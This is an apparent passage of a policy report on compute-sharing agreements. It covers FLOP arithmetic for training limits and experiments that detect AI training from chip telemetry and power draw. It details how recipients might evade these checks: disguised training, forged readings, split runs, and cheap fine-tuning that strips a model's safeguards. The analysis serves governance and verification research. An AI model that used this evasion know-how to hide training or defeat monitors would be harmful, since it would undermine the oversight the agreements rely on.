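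If the processor only verifies, it might report roughly where the chip is or how much training it has done. That could deter resale, because the supplier would notice and could refuse further sales. It would not stop anyone willing to forgo further purchases. Aarne and Petrie add that a government might let some of its chips "go missing" into a secret data centre and blame thieves, which would be plausible as long as some chips really do go missing.

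An enforcing processor could disable the chip away from a trusted landmark, block large training runs without authorisation, or shut the chip down when its licence expires. A stolen chip would then be of little use for forbidden work. But if the supplier has to renew the licence every month, it can still shut the centre down as a host could, and the recipient would have gained little independence by taking delivery. Aarne and Petrie's alternative is a fixed set of rules that the chips enforce on everyone, and that can change only when all or most members of the agreement sign the change. No single supplier could then shut the centre down over an unrelated quarrel, but the supplier also could not act alone against a breach that the rules did not cover. It would also be impossible to write rules that catch every harmful job, because harm often depends on what people do with the result.

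In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for wide access supported by the same kind of hardware. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes mainly about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but his argument extends to chips. He argues that most countries cannot train a leading model, and that if richer states also restrict what those countries can download, people will turn to smuggled chips, lightly regulated providers and models on their own computers, where nobody supervises them. He therefore wants models to circulate widely while the chips check how people use them. For example, the chips might limit the computing power available to an unverified job. An international institution somewhat like the IAEA would oversee the system.

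Gomes gives good reasons to expect evasion under a plain ban, but they are weaker against hosting, because he accepts that monitored clouds with subsidised access would keep more of the activity visible to auditors. The research centre's grant could be provided as this kind of access. His preference for checks in the hardware rests more on sovereignty, since states would not have to depend on a few foreign clouds. However, these checks require chips that hardly anyone has yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that new hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace the old, and Gomes also treats existing chips as a problem for the transition. Small models that run on an ordinary laptop would escape the checks altogether.

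### Sharing finished models instead

A supplier could avoid much of this trouble by sharing only finished models. Most AI users never train anything, so a finished model would be enough for them. A writer in Just Security, an online law and security policy journal, argues that the United States would gain more lasting leverage over China by renting out compute or exporting models and applications than by selling chips.

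If the supplier runs the model, the recipient again depends on a foreign host that can read its questions and close its account, and it has less freedom than it would with rented chips. Cost may also be a barrier. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. If the recipient downloads the weights and runs the model itself, nobody can take the model away, but the recipient needs chips.

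A fixed model would also be poorly suited to much of the research centre's work. The centre wants to adapt a speech model to languages that few companies support, and Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models serve English speakers best. The supplier could offer fine-tuning as a service, but customers could misuse it. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a commercial model's safeguards through its maker's own fine-tuning service, using ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. Ho and colleagues expect that their Collaborative would be limited in how widely it could distribute general-purpose models, because the models can also be used for harm. They also question how much poorer societies would gain without better education and infrastructure.

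Aarne and Petrie suggest a combination in which the supplier would place a finished model on secure chips in the recipient's country. The recipient could use the model privately and the supplier could not withdraw it, but nobody could copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would address the fear of being cut off and most of the worry about confidentiality, provided the chips were as secure as the design requires.

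### Claims that evidence could settle

How much independence a state should give up in return for computing power is a political question. Much of the rest of the disagreement is about facts.

| Claim | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The shared chips are numerous enough for a training run that the agreement forbids | Either form is fairly safe, and heavy supervision is a waste |
| A host can recognise forbidden training in time to stop it, without reading the customer's data | Hosting limits only the total hours, or costs the recipient its privacy |
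| Identity checks reveal who is really using an account | An outsider can use the recipient's share without moving a single chip |
| Inspections or location checks reveal missing chips before someone completes a forbidden run on them | Delivered chips can become part of another state's cluster |
| Limits built into a chip hold against an owner who has years alone with it | Delivery has no dependable equivalent of the host's off switch |
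| Suppliers cut recipients off for breaches and not over unrelated disputes | Recipients have good reason to insist on their own hardware |

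## How much training an allocation allows

Multiplication mostly settles whether 1,000 H100-equivalents are enough for a forbidden training run. The size of a run is

training FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

The peak rate is the most operations one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful training work. If each of the research centre's 1,000 chips peaks at 10^15 FLOP a second and the staff achieve 40 per cent utilisation, the machine performs 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP a second. At that rate, it reaches 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^24 in 29 days and 10^26 in nearly eight years.

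These times depend on how much useful work each chip is assumed to do. Scher and colleagues assume about 2.5 times as much as assumed here, so by their figures the chips can reach 10^22 FLOP within three hours. Part of the difference can come from the number format, because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

A supplier that wants a guarantee should therefore assume that the chips run at their maximum speed. At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic for a whole year, which no real job achieves, 1,000 H100s would perform 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A one-year grant of 1,000 chips therefore cannot by itself produce a run of 10^26 FLOP, however skilled or dishonest the centre's staff are. But on the same assumptions, the chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under six days.

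The same formula converts an allowance of chip-hours into FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. An award of 50,000 chip-hours for a rainfall model allows about 7 × 10^22 FLOP at that utilisation, and could not reach 10^24 even at full 8-bit speed. But 7 × 10^22 FLOP is still about seven times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

### Compared with the largest runs

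Epoch AI's data summary lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is probably no longer the record. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, its largest run so far. PC Gamer identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, which has about two and a half times the H100's peak rate.

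OpenAI's total in FLOP is not public, but the formula gives a rough estimate. A frontier run typically lasts about 100 days, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 such chips would perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower, but either way the research centre would need decades to match it.

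A training run by Marin, an open research project that trains its models in public, is a closer match for the centre's grant. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its weights for any one token (a word or part of a word) and trains on 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run takes 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Marin announced the run on 2 September 2026 and expected it to finish on 1 December. About 800 H100s could do that much work in that time, so the donation is roughly the size of the centre's grant.

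| Training run or limit | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 7 hours |
| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 29 days |
| Marin's 2026 run | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10 weeks |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimated | 2.1 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| Threshold in a revoked US order | 10^26 | 8 years |
| Grok 4 (2025), estimated | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), rough calculation | 9 × 10^26 | 70 years |

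Whether the grant is a concern therefore depends on the limit. The centre could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in a month, and a charitable project like Marin's would already have broken it. If the ban were set at 10^26 FLOP, the supplier could hand over the chips without worrying about a breach.

Between these limits, the amount of training depends on how long the recipient is willing to let a run continue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk. The centre would need about nine and a half months to reach that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, since a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can often finish sooner.

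Seferis and Fist are more cautious and assume that a developer might accept 18 months. They regard a run as effectively prevented if it would take three years or more, because the field would have advanced too far by then. At 40 per cent utilisation, reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years would take about 2,600 H100s, but reaching 10^24 would take only 26. By this test, the centre's grant is safe under the higher limit, though just four of its 125 servers would be too many under the lower one. The test is less reassuring under an agreement that halts progress, because a slow forbidden run loses much less of its value when nobody else is advancing.

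### Allocations add up

A cap on a single allocation does not limit a project's total compute. Developers routinely save a model's weights and resume training later, so a run can continue from one month's allowance to the next. At 40 per cent utilisation, the centre's chips perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, but only slightly more than 10^24 in any one month.

Grants from different suppliers add up in the same way, and so do grants to neighbouring states. Ten centres with 1,000 H100s each could reach 10^26 FLOP in nine and a half months if they worked together without any loss of speed. A supplier that checked each grant separately would find each centre far too small for such a training run. It would need to add up the compute across its whole sharing programme, and preferably include other suppliers' programmes and the recipients' own chips.

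A limit on training therefore has to cover a model's total training across jobs, which a bill for chip-hours does not show. The host can either find out which weights each job started from or treat a year's twelve monthly jobs as one job until the centre shows otherwise.

Seferis and Fist favour the second approach. They study "compute structuring", dividing or altering a job to stay below a regulatory threshold. In their proposal, cloud providers would verify customers' identities, keep basic usage records and report large jobs to a central body. That body would add up the compute used by jobs that might belong to the same run and ask for an inspection if the total was too high. They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", mostly because providers already collect much of the information. They argue from stated assumptions and did not test the proposal on real customers.

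Their assumptions suit a limit of 10^26 FLOP much better than one of 10^24. They expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of hosting a frontier run, and so few customers to be able to pay for one that false alarms would do little harm. But many universities and companies can obtain the few dozen chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in three years. The records would also have to start well below the limit. Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs from 10^24 FLOP upwards to enforce a limit of 10^26. At the same ratio, enforcing a limit of 10^24 would mean examining every job above 10^22, including seven-hour jobs on the centre's machine, so inspectors would spend much of their time on honest researchers.

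Delivered hardware produces no provider records. Unless the chips keep a trustworthy count of the computation they perform, the supplier has to assume that every chip it shipped has been running at full speed since it arrived.

### Training across several sites

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail in one case, when the parts of a split run can train almost independently of one another. How close developers are to training this way matters for any programme that spreads chips across many small sites.

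*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator, though no project had fully achieved this by July 2025. Both benefit from newer algorithms that reduce the data that groups of chips need to exchange, often by a factor of up to 500.

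Kryś and colleagues conclude that these algorithms make it significantly easier to split a run among providers, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. They expect these split runs to be hard to detect unless providers share information, and they think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. Seferis and Fist are less worried about the same kind of algorithm, because a frontier model is so large that even a thousandth of the usual traffic between sites would be noticeable, and each site would need a large cluster. Their argument is convincing for runs of 10^26 FLOP but weaker for runs of 10^24, where the clusters and the traffic could be much smaller.

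The decentralised runs that Kryś and colleagues describe were small. By July 2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion weights using chips on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. The models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size, though the start-ups were mainly trying to show that such training could work. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the research centre could do it alone in under two days. The field was changing quickly, so a negotiator should not treat the 2025 scale as a lasting limit.

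Splitting a training run does not reduce the number of operations it needs. Kryś and colleagues stress this in arguing that large chip stocks and chip export controls will continue to matter. A supplier can therefore still set a valid upper limit on how much training a group of states could do by adding up the capacity of all the chips they could combine, wherever the chips are.

### The same FLOP buys more each year

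A fixed limit on FLOP permits more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, and Seferis and Fist use the same figure. At that rate, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that would take 10^26 FLOP and eight years to train on the centre's machine today would take 10^24 FLOP and a month by early 2031, when chips delivered now might still be running.

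This has already happened on a smaller scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both figures are less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, an older and weaker model. However, the threefold rate is an average from past language models. The centre would also benefit only from methods it knew about, and leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

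Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so the centre's machine could train better models each year while falling further behind the leaders. That would reassure a supplier whose main fear was a new competitor, but not one that feared a model able to help build a biological weapon, because such a model would be dangerous even if someone else had a better one.

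More training also does not reliably produce a better model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. These comparisons count only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A state that copied a published method could skip many of those experiments and put more of its allocation into the final run.

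### Starting from someone else's model

The centre could fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning a downloaded model with 23 billion active weights on a billion tokens, about as much text as several thousand books, would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula. The centre's machine could do that in about six minutes, or in a morning if it started slowly and utilisation was poor. The centre could repeat the process seventy times before reaching 10^22 FLOP.

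Most such jobs would be harmless, such as teaching the model a local language. But Seferis and Fist acknowledge that removing the safeguards from an open-weight model also takes little compute, and that their method, which detects large training runs, would not prevent it. They think the problem mostly concerns future models because today's are arguably safe. That judgement depends on which models people publish next. A limit low enough to catch harmful fine-tuning would also catch nearly all the adaptation work the grant is meant to support.

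### Inference does not count as training

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more compute when it answers, so that it can reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best result. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that the thresholds in the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice do not cover inference. He suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that compensated with heavy inference. These numbers are illustrative, but they fall on either side of the gap between a safe grant and a risky one.

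The centre would have plenty of compute for inference, which takes about two operations per active weight per token, a third as many as training. Chips usually run well below their peak during inference because much of the time goes to moving data from memory. Even at 10 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s could produce about two million tokens a second from a model the size of Marin's, enough for about 40,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Those copies might translate for every clinic in the country or search foreign software for weaknesses, and a limit on training FLOP would not restrict either use.

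H100-equivalents are also an unreliable measure of how much inference a grant allows. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference also depends on memory and communication between chips, so two grants with the same number of H100-equivalents may support quite different amounts of inference. A supplier worried about heavy inference would have to limit it separately.

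### Skill, data and purpose

The formula gives the most training a machine could do, but a real team may achieve far less. Marin needed 18 trillion tokens of suitable data and engineers who could keep a large run going for three months. A centre that specialises in rainfall and disease forecasting may have neither, though it could download public data and hire engineers. The supplier can count chips at the border much more easily than it can judge how quickly the centre's staff are learning.

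Inspectors could not reliably estimate training compute from a finished model either. When developers publish too little information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. In checks against models whose compute it knew, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. As of mid-2025, it had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but might have exceeded it. If the centre's records disappeared, testing its model might reveal a run a hundred times the allowed size, but probably not one twice the allowed size.

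A total in chip-hours also doesn't show what the chips were used for, because the 700,000 chip-hours that would complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP could equally have gone into thousands of weather simulations.

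## Experiments in telling training from other work

A supplier that wants to know whether a month of chip-hours went into one training run or thousands of weather simulations can monitor the chips as they run. Workload classification relies on outward signs such as power draw, so nobody has to read the customer's code or data. Scher and colleagues left open whether such signs can separate training from inference, and researchers have published several experiments to test this since June 2026. In the laboratory, the signs separate the two quite well. But the research centre is allowed to do some training, so the supplier also has to identify which training it has detected.

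### What training looks like from outside

Inference needs only a forward pass, which runs the text through the model's weights. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the weights, and an update that applies them. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it, and roughly three times the energy.

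Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue from this that evaders can shift their energy use but cannot avoid it without giving up training. This is true for a fixed amount of text, but a monitor does not know how much text the chip has processed. A chip uses about as much energy to process three pages without training as it does to train on one. The total load is no more informative. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 megawatt, as do some other facilities.

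The pattern of power use over time is more revealing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables. They found that the weight update stands out most, as a brief, deep dip in power, probably because the chip is mostly waiting for its memory. When a large cluster is training a model, its chips calculate together and pause about once a second to combine their corrections. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which power falls by about 30 per cent during each pause. Training chips also exchange far more data with one another than chips doing inference.

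Inference can still look much like training, particularly while a model reads a long prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busier than writing the answer does. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic fell within the range they had measured for training. A classifier that relied on this balance alone would often be wrong, so they built one that detects patterns over several seconds.

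### A test on 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training jobs, 352 were inference jobs and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Every second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Taking these readings does not noticeably slow the chip.

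For each 30-second window, the researchers turned the readings into 166 numbers that describe averages, variation and rhythm. They then trained a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, and tested it on runs left out of its training data. It classified 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 per cent of the windows recorded during training workloads, and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others.

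The classifier also worked on chip models it had not been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4 per cent of the time on undisguised work. A classifier trained on just one chip model did much worse, especially when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A supplier would therefore need recordings from a good range of chip models, but not necessarily from the exact model it had given the research centre.

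### Disguised training

Nearly half of the training runs (421) were attempts to disguise training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round on the disguises from that round. The classifier then detected all the disguises it had been trained on. To estimate how well it would detect a new one, they left each family out of the classifier's training data in turn and tested it on that family.

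On average, it detected 92.2 per cent of these unfamiliar disguises, but the average hides a wide spread:

| Kind of disguise, when new to the classifier | Detected |
|---|---|
| Training across several chips (four families) | 99.6 to 100% |
| Training on one chip, evader cannot see inside the classifier (14 families) | 59 to 100% |
| Evader has studied an earlier version of the classifier (two families) | 43 to 87% |

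The result for several chips is the most relevant to a forbidden training run, which needs many chips working together. Rahman and Tajdari think such runs are harder to hide because the traffic between chips gives the classifier more information. However, they tested at most eight chips in a single machine, equivalent to one of the research centre's 125 servers. The experiments did not cover runs across many servers, which use different network equipment. The evaders also used only a standard programming framework, whereas a skilled team could write its own low-level code.

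It could be quite common under a treaty for the evader to know the classifier, although Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario, comparable to stealing it from the regulator. A state that agrees to monitoring will probably want to inspect the software, if only to check that it does not spy on anything else, and Rahman and Tajdari have published their own classifier so that others can attack it. A supplier should therefore plan for something nearer 43 per cent than 99, unless it can keep its classifier secret or update it often.

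Even flagging 43 per cent of windows might be enough to catch a run that lasts a month. If the classifier flagged that share in every disguised run, and about 3 per cent in innocent work, the difference would be obvious within an hour. But the classifier could average 43 per cent by flagging nearly every window in some disguised runs and almost none in others. An evader would then only have to find a run that it misses.

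### Who takes the readings

All these results assume that nobody can forge the readings. This is reasonable for hosted access, where the operator can take the readings itself, though it would have to do so from outside the virtual machines because the researchers may be administrators inside them. With delivered hardware, the readings pass through software that the recipient controls, so the recipient could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would need tamper-resistant hardware in that case.

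In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) test a chip without trusting it or the computer around it. They send the chip a puzzle that requires a known amount of work and time the reply. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. Some puzzles test how much the chip can do in parallel, and others consist of steps that it has to do one after another. Others use matrix multiplications, which account for most of the work in AI models. A separate test checks whether data is really in the chip's own memory.

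A supplier could use such puzzles to test a claim that the centre's chips were idle last night, provided it sent them at the time. The puzzles show how busy a chip is but don't identify the work it is doing. Monfared and colleagues offer the timings as rough indicators, not proof.

WAVE, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, reads the chip in much finer detail, using 24 counters for each small program that the chip executes. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identifies different kinds of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, which is a different task from detecting training. They also report that the reading makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. A host might accept that slowdown for an occasional spot check, but could not monitor a working data centre this way.

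Inspectors could also measure from outside with their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe did this on a single H200, a close relative of the H100. From five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule to detect the dip during the weight update raised that to at least 98 per cent.

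Measuring power outside the chip can also reveal activity that the chip's own readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power draw at the wall socket and compared it with the chip's power reading. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some of the disguises.

Putting a probe on every chip would require a thousand probes in the recipient's server room and someone to make sure nobody touched them. One meter on the building's power supply would be far simpler. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter, taking only two readings a second, detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised large training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They tried eight ways of hiding training, and only an extreme form of one of them hid a large share of the five-minute windows.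 However, these results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the part that represents inference, which they built themselves, has not been checked against real recordings. They plan to repeat the work with measurements from many real chips.

### What a disguise costs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) expressed doubt about this whole approach. It suggested that a state might fool simple classifiers by making its training perhaps 20 per cent less efficient, a loss it could easily tolerate. It rated the feasibility of classifying workloads by how hard the chips are working as "medium", meaning that some technical innovation was still needed. The ratings assume strong political will, and the report expresses low confidence in most of them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated classification as ready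 for use with cooperative customers but noted that nobody had yet systematically tested it against deliberate evasion.

The newer experiments suggest that evasion wastes more compute than earlier results indicated. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The strongest disguise in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues did not slow the chips, but in a small trial, training a model to the same standard took 93 per cent more compute.

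Rahman and Tajdari consider such penalties prohibitive at the frontier, where a run may already occupy 100,000 chips for months. The penalties would matter much less to the research centre under a low limit. Its machine can reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and a 93 per cent penalty would extend that to 56 days for the same model. A government that wanted the model badly enough would probably wait the extra month.

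### Ten thousand jobs

Even with an error rate of 3 per cent, most alarms will be false if forbidden jobs are rare enough. Suppose the centre and other recipients run 10,000 jobs, of which one is forbidden training and the rest involve no training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would almost certainly flag the forbidden job. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the other 9,999, or about 306 jobs, so only about 0.3 per cent of the alarms would be true.

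An inspector who spent a day on each alarm would need more than a working year to find the one offender, and might become less careful after a few dozen false alarms. A supplier could raise the classifier's threshold to flag fewer innocent jobs, but the classifier would then miss more disguised ones.

The example applies error rates for 30-second windows to whole jobs, which may overstate or understate the error rate for jobs. An hour-long job contains 120 windows. Suppose each innocent window had an independent 3.06 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged. If one flagged window were enough for an alarm, about 98 per cent of innocent hour-long jobs would trigger one. If most of the windows had to be flagged, almost none would. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next.

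Kimpson and colleagues show a sound way to combine evidence from successive windows. Their test compares each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run, and finds the fraction, p, that look at least as much like training. It gives the window a score of 1/(2√p) and multiplies the scores together as the day goes on. A window with p at 0.01 scores 5, while a typical one, with p at 0.5, scores about 0.7, so the product tends to shrink when there is no large training run. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which would take five windows in a row with p at 0.01.

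Harmless windows score 1 on average, so if the windows are independent, the product of a harmless workload's scores has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever passing 1,000. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of single windows. Against it, this test caught 87 per cent of runs within a day, but would have missed most of the rest no matter how long it continued.

With these figures, 10,000 day-long jobs would produce about ten false alarms, and the one forbidden job would have an 87 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. About 8 per cent of alarms would be true. An inspector could work through them in a fortnight, so watching a whole job before raising an alarm is well worth it. But this removes only temporary errors. If a permitted job looks like training all day, the product will keep growing.

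### Permitted training sets off the alarm

Much of the research centre's permitted work is fine-tuning, which uses the same forward and backward passes as a forbidden training run, so even a classifier that detected training perfectly would flag all of these permitted jobs.

Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs are permitted training. The same error rates then give these results:

| Kind of job | Jobs | Flagged |
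|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 1 | 1 |
| Permitted training | 2,000 | 1,978 |
| Other permitted work | 7,999 | 245 |

Now only about one alarm in 2,200 is true, and in most of the false ones the classifier has correctly detected training. A better classifier would remove the 245 alarms caused by misclassification, but not the 1,978 caused by actual training. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their meter, which would also pick up any fine-tuning or small training runs a facility was allowed to do.

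Whether a training run is permitted depends on facts that the chips' power draw does not show, such as how much training the model had already received, who will use it, and for what. Thirty seconds of power data from the middle of a forbidden run might look just like thirty seconds from an approved run on the same machine.

### Checking against a declaration

One remedy is to require the centre to declare its work, and then check for work that does not match. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 chip. He recorded the chip's current while it was idle, processing prompts and generating answers, and built a monitor that raises an alarm when the current differs from those recordings. The monitor, which needs no examples of training or disguises, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including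 training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among declared inference on the test day, typically within three seconds.

An alarm from this monitor means that work is undeclared, but the work may not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. This would be the correct response under an agreement that required the centre to declare everything, and inspectors could start by asking for an explanation.

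The recordings have to be complete, and inspectors have to watch them being made. When Kimpson left out the recordings of the idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm for nearly all the time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. But if some training gets into the recordings, by accident or by design, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends periodically testing the monitor with known training, although even a monitor that passes may miss training that looks more like the declared work.

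Ready-made classifiers have a related weakness. Kimpson tried two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One applied the label "training" to every window in which the chip was reading prompts. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the disguised runs. An inspector could not have told from the classifiers alone which result to expect.

Kimpson's method would suit a translation service that runs the same model for months. It would not suit research well, because the centre's staff may write a new program every week, and each would need its own recordings. One recording session per program would probably not be enough, since in a rough check, a monitor given recordings from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. The method would also need to be more accurate for large-scale use. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work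 on one chip, which was idle for most of that time. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour.

### Adding up the training

For the centre's research, a classifier is more useful for keeping a running total of training compute than for triggering an alarm. Suppose the centre's 1,000 chips run for 720,000 chip-hours in a month, of which 30 per cent, or 216,000, is training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would count about 229,000 chip-hours of training. The 6 per cent overcount hardly matters, because at 40 per cent utilisation the total is roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^24. The supplier would have no reason to look further that month. If the total kept growing at this rate, it would pass 10^24 in the fourth month, and the supplier would then need to know whether the chips had trained one model or many.

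The total would be much less reliable if the centre disguised its training. A classifier that detected only 43 per cent of that training would leave the rest out of the total. The supplier could allow for this by counting all chip-hours not classified as training as if they were, unless the centre could show otherwise.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The centre would keep a register of its jobs, and inspectors would confirm some of them by rerunning short parts in a data centre that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. If inspectors could account for 90 per cent of the centre's chip-hours, the remaining 72,000 a month would allow about 10^23 FLOP a month, and a hidden run would take nearly ten months to reach 10^24. But training jobs often repeat calculations to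 save memory, so the chips may do 50 per cent more work than the declared job needs. An operator could hide other work by reporting it as repeated calculations.

A power meter is a poor substitute for the register. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect meter could fail to rule out. The energy for one operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the values being multiplied, so the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of work. In the worst case they found, on Nvidia's older A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work might use a faster format. When they also let the inspector rerun the declared work and observe more of the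 chip's settings, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

That would be more than enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. But if the same percentage held for the centre's H100s, 5.9 per cent of a year's capacity would be nearly 2 × 10^24 operations, about twice the lower limit.

The supplier could also make large training runs harder rather than try to recognise them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links between them. Inference on text would work normally, but a training run that needed more than one group would be much slower. According to the paper, this could be done within a year using existing network equipment, but better methods for distributed training could defeat it. A single group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24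 FLOP and over sixty years to reach 10^26. If the chips were in the centre's own building, inspectors would have to check the cables regularly, whereas a host could set the limits itself.

None of these methods shows what a model is for, so enforcing a list of permitted subjects would still require someone to look inside the jobs. Classification can help an inspector choose which jobs to inspect, and the inspector can then compare them with a register.

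### Training that consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model tries a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model generates its attempts by ordinary inference, and only the weight adjustment needs a backward pass.

When a model trains on its own attempts, a rough calculation suggests that much of the work could look like inference. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If chips run at 10 per cent utilisation while writing and 40 per cent while training, they would spend 57 per cent of their time writing even if they trained on every attempt. If they trained on only one attempt in ten, they would spend 93 per cent of their time writing. Developers can also assign the two tasks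 to different chips, so that the writing chips never run a backward pass. A classifier that examined those chips individually would correctly label their work as inference, even though it was part of a training run.

Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their ordinary training jobs, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only more conventional kinds of training, so their accuracy figures may not hold for reinforcement learning. Traffic between the chips that generate text and the chips that train the model might reveal it, because the generating chips periodically need new copies of the weights, but this would need testing.

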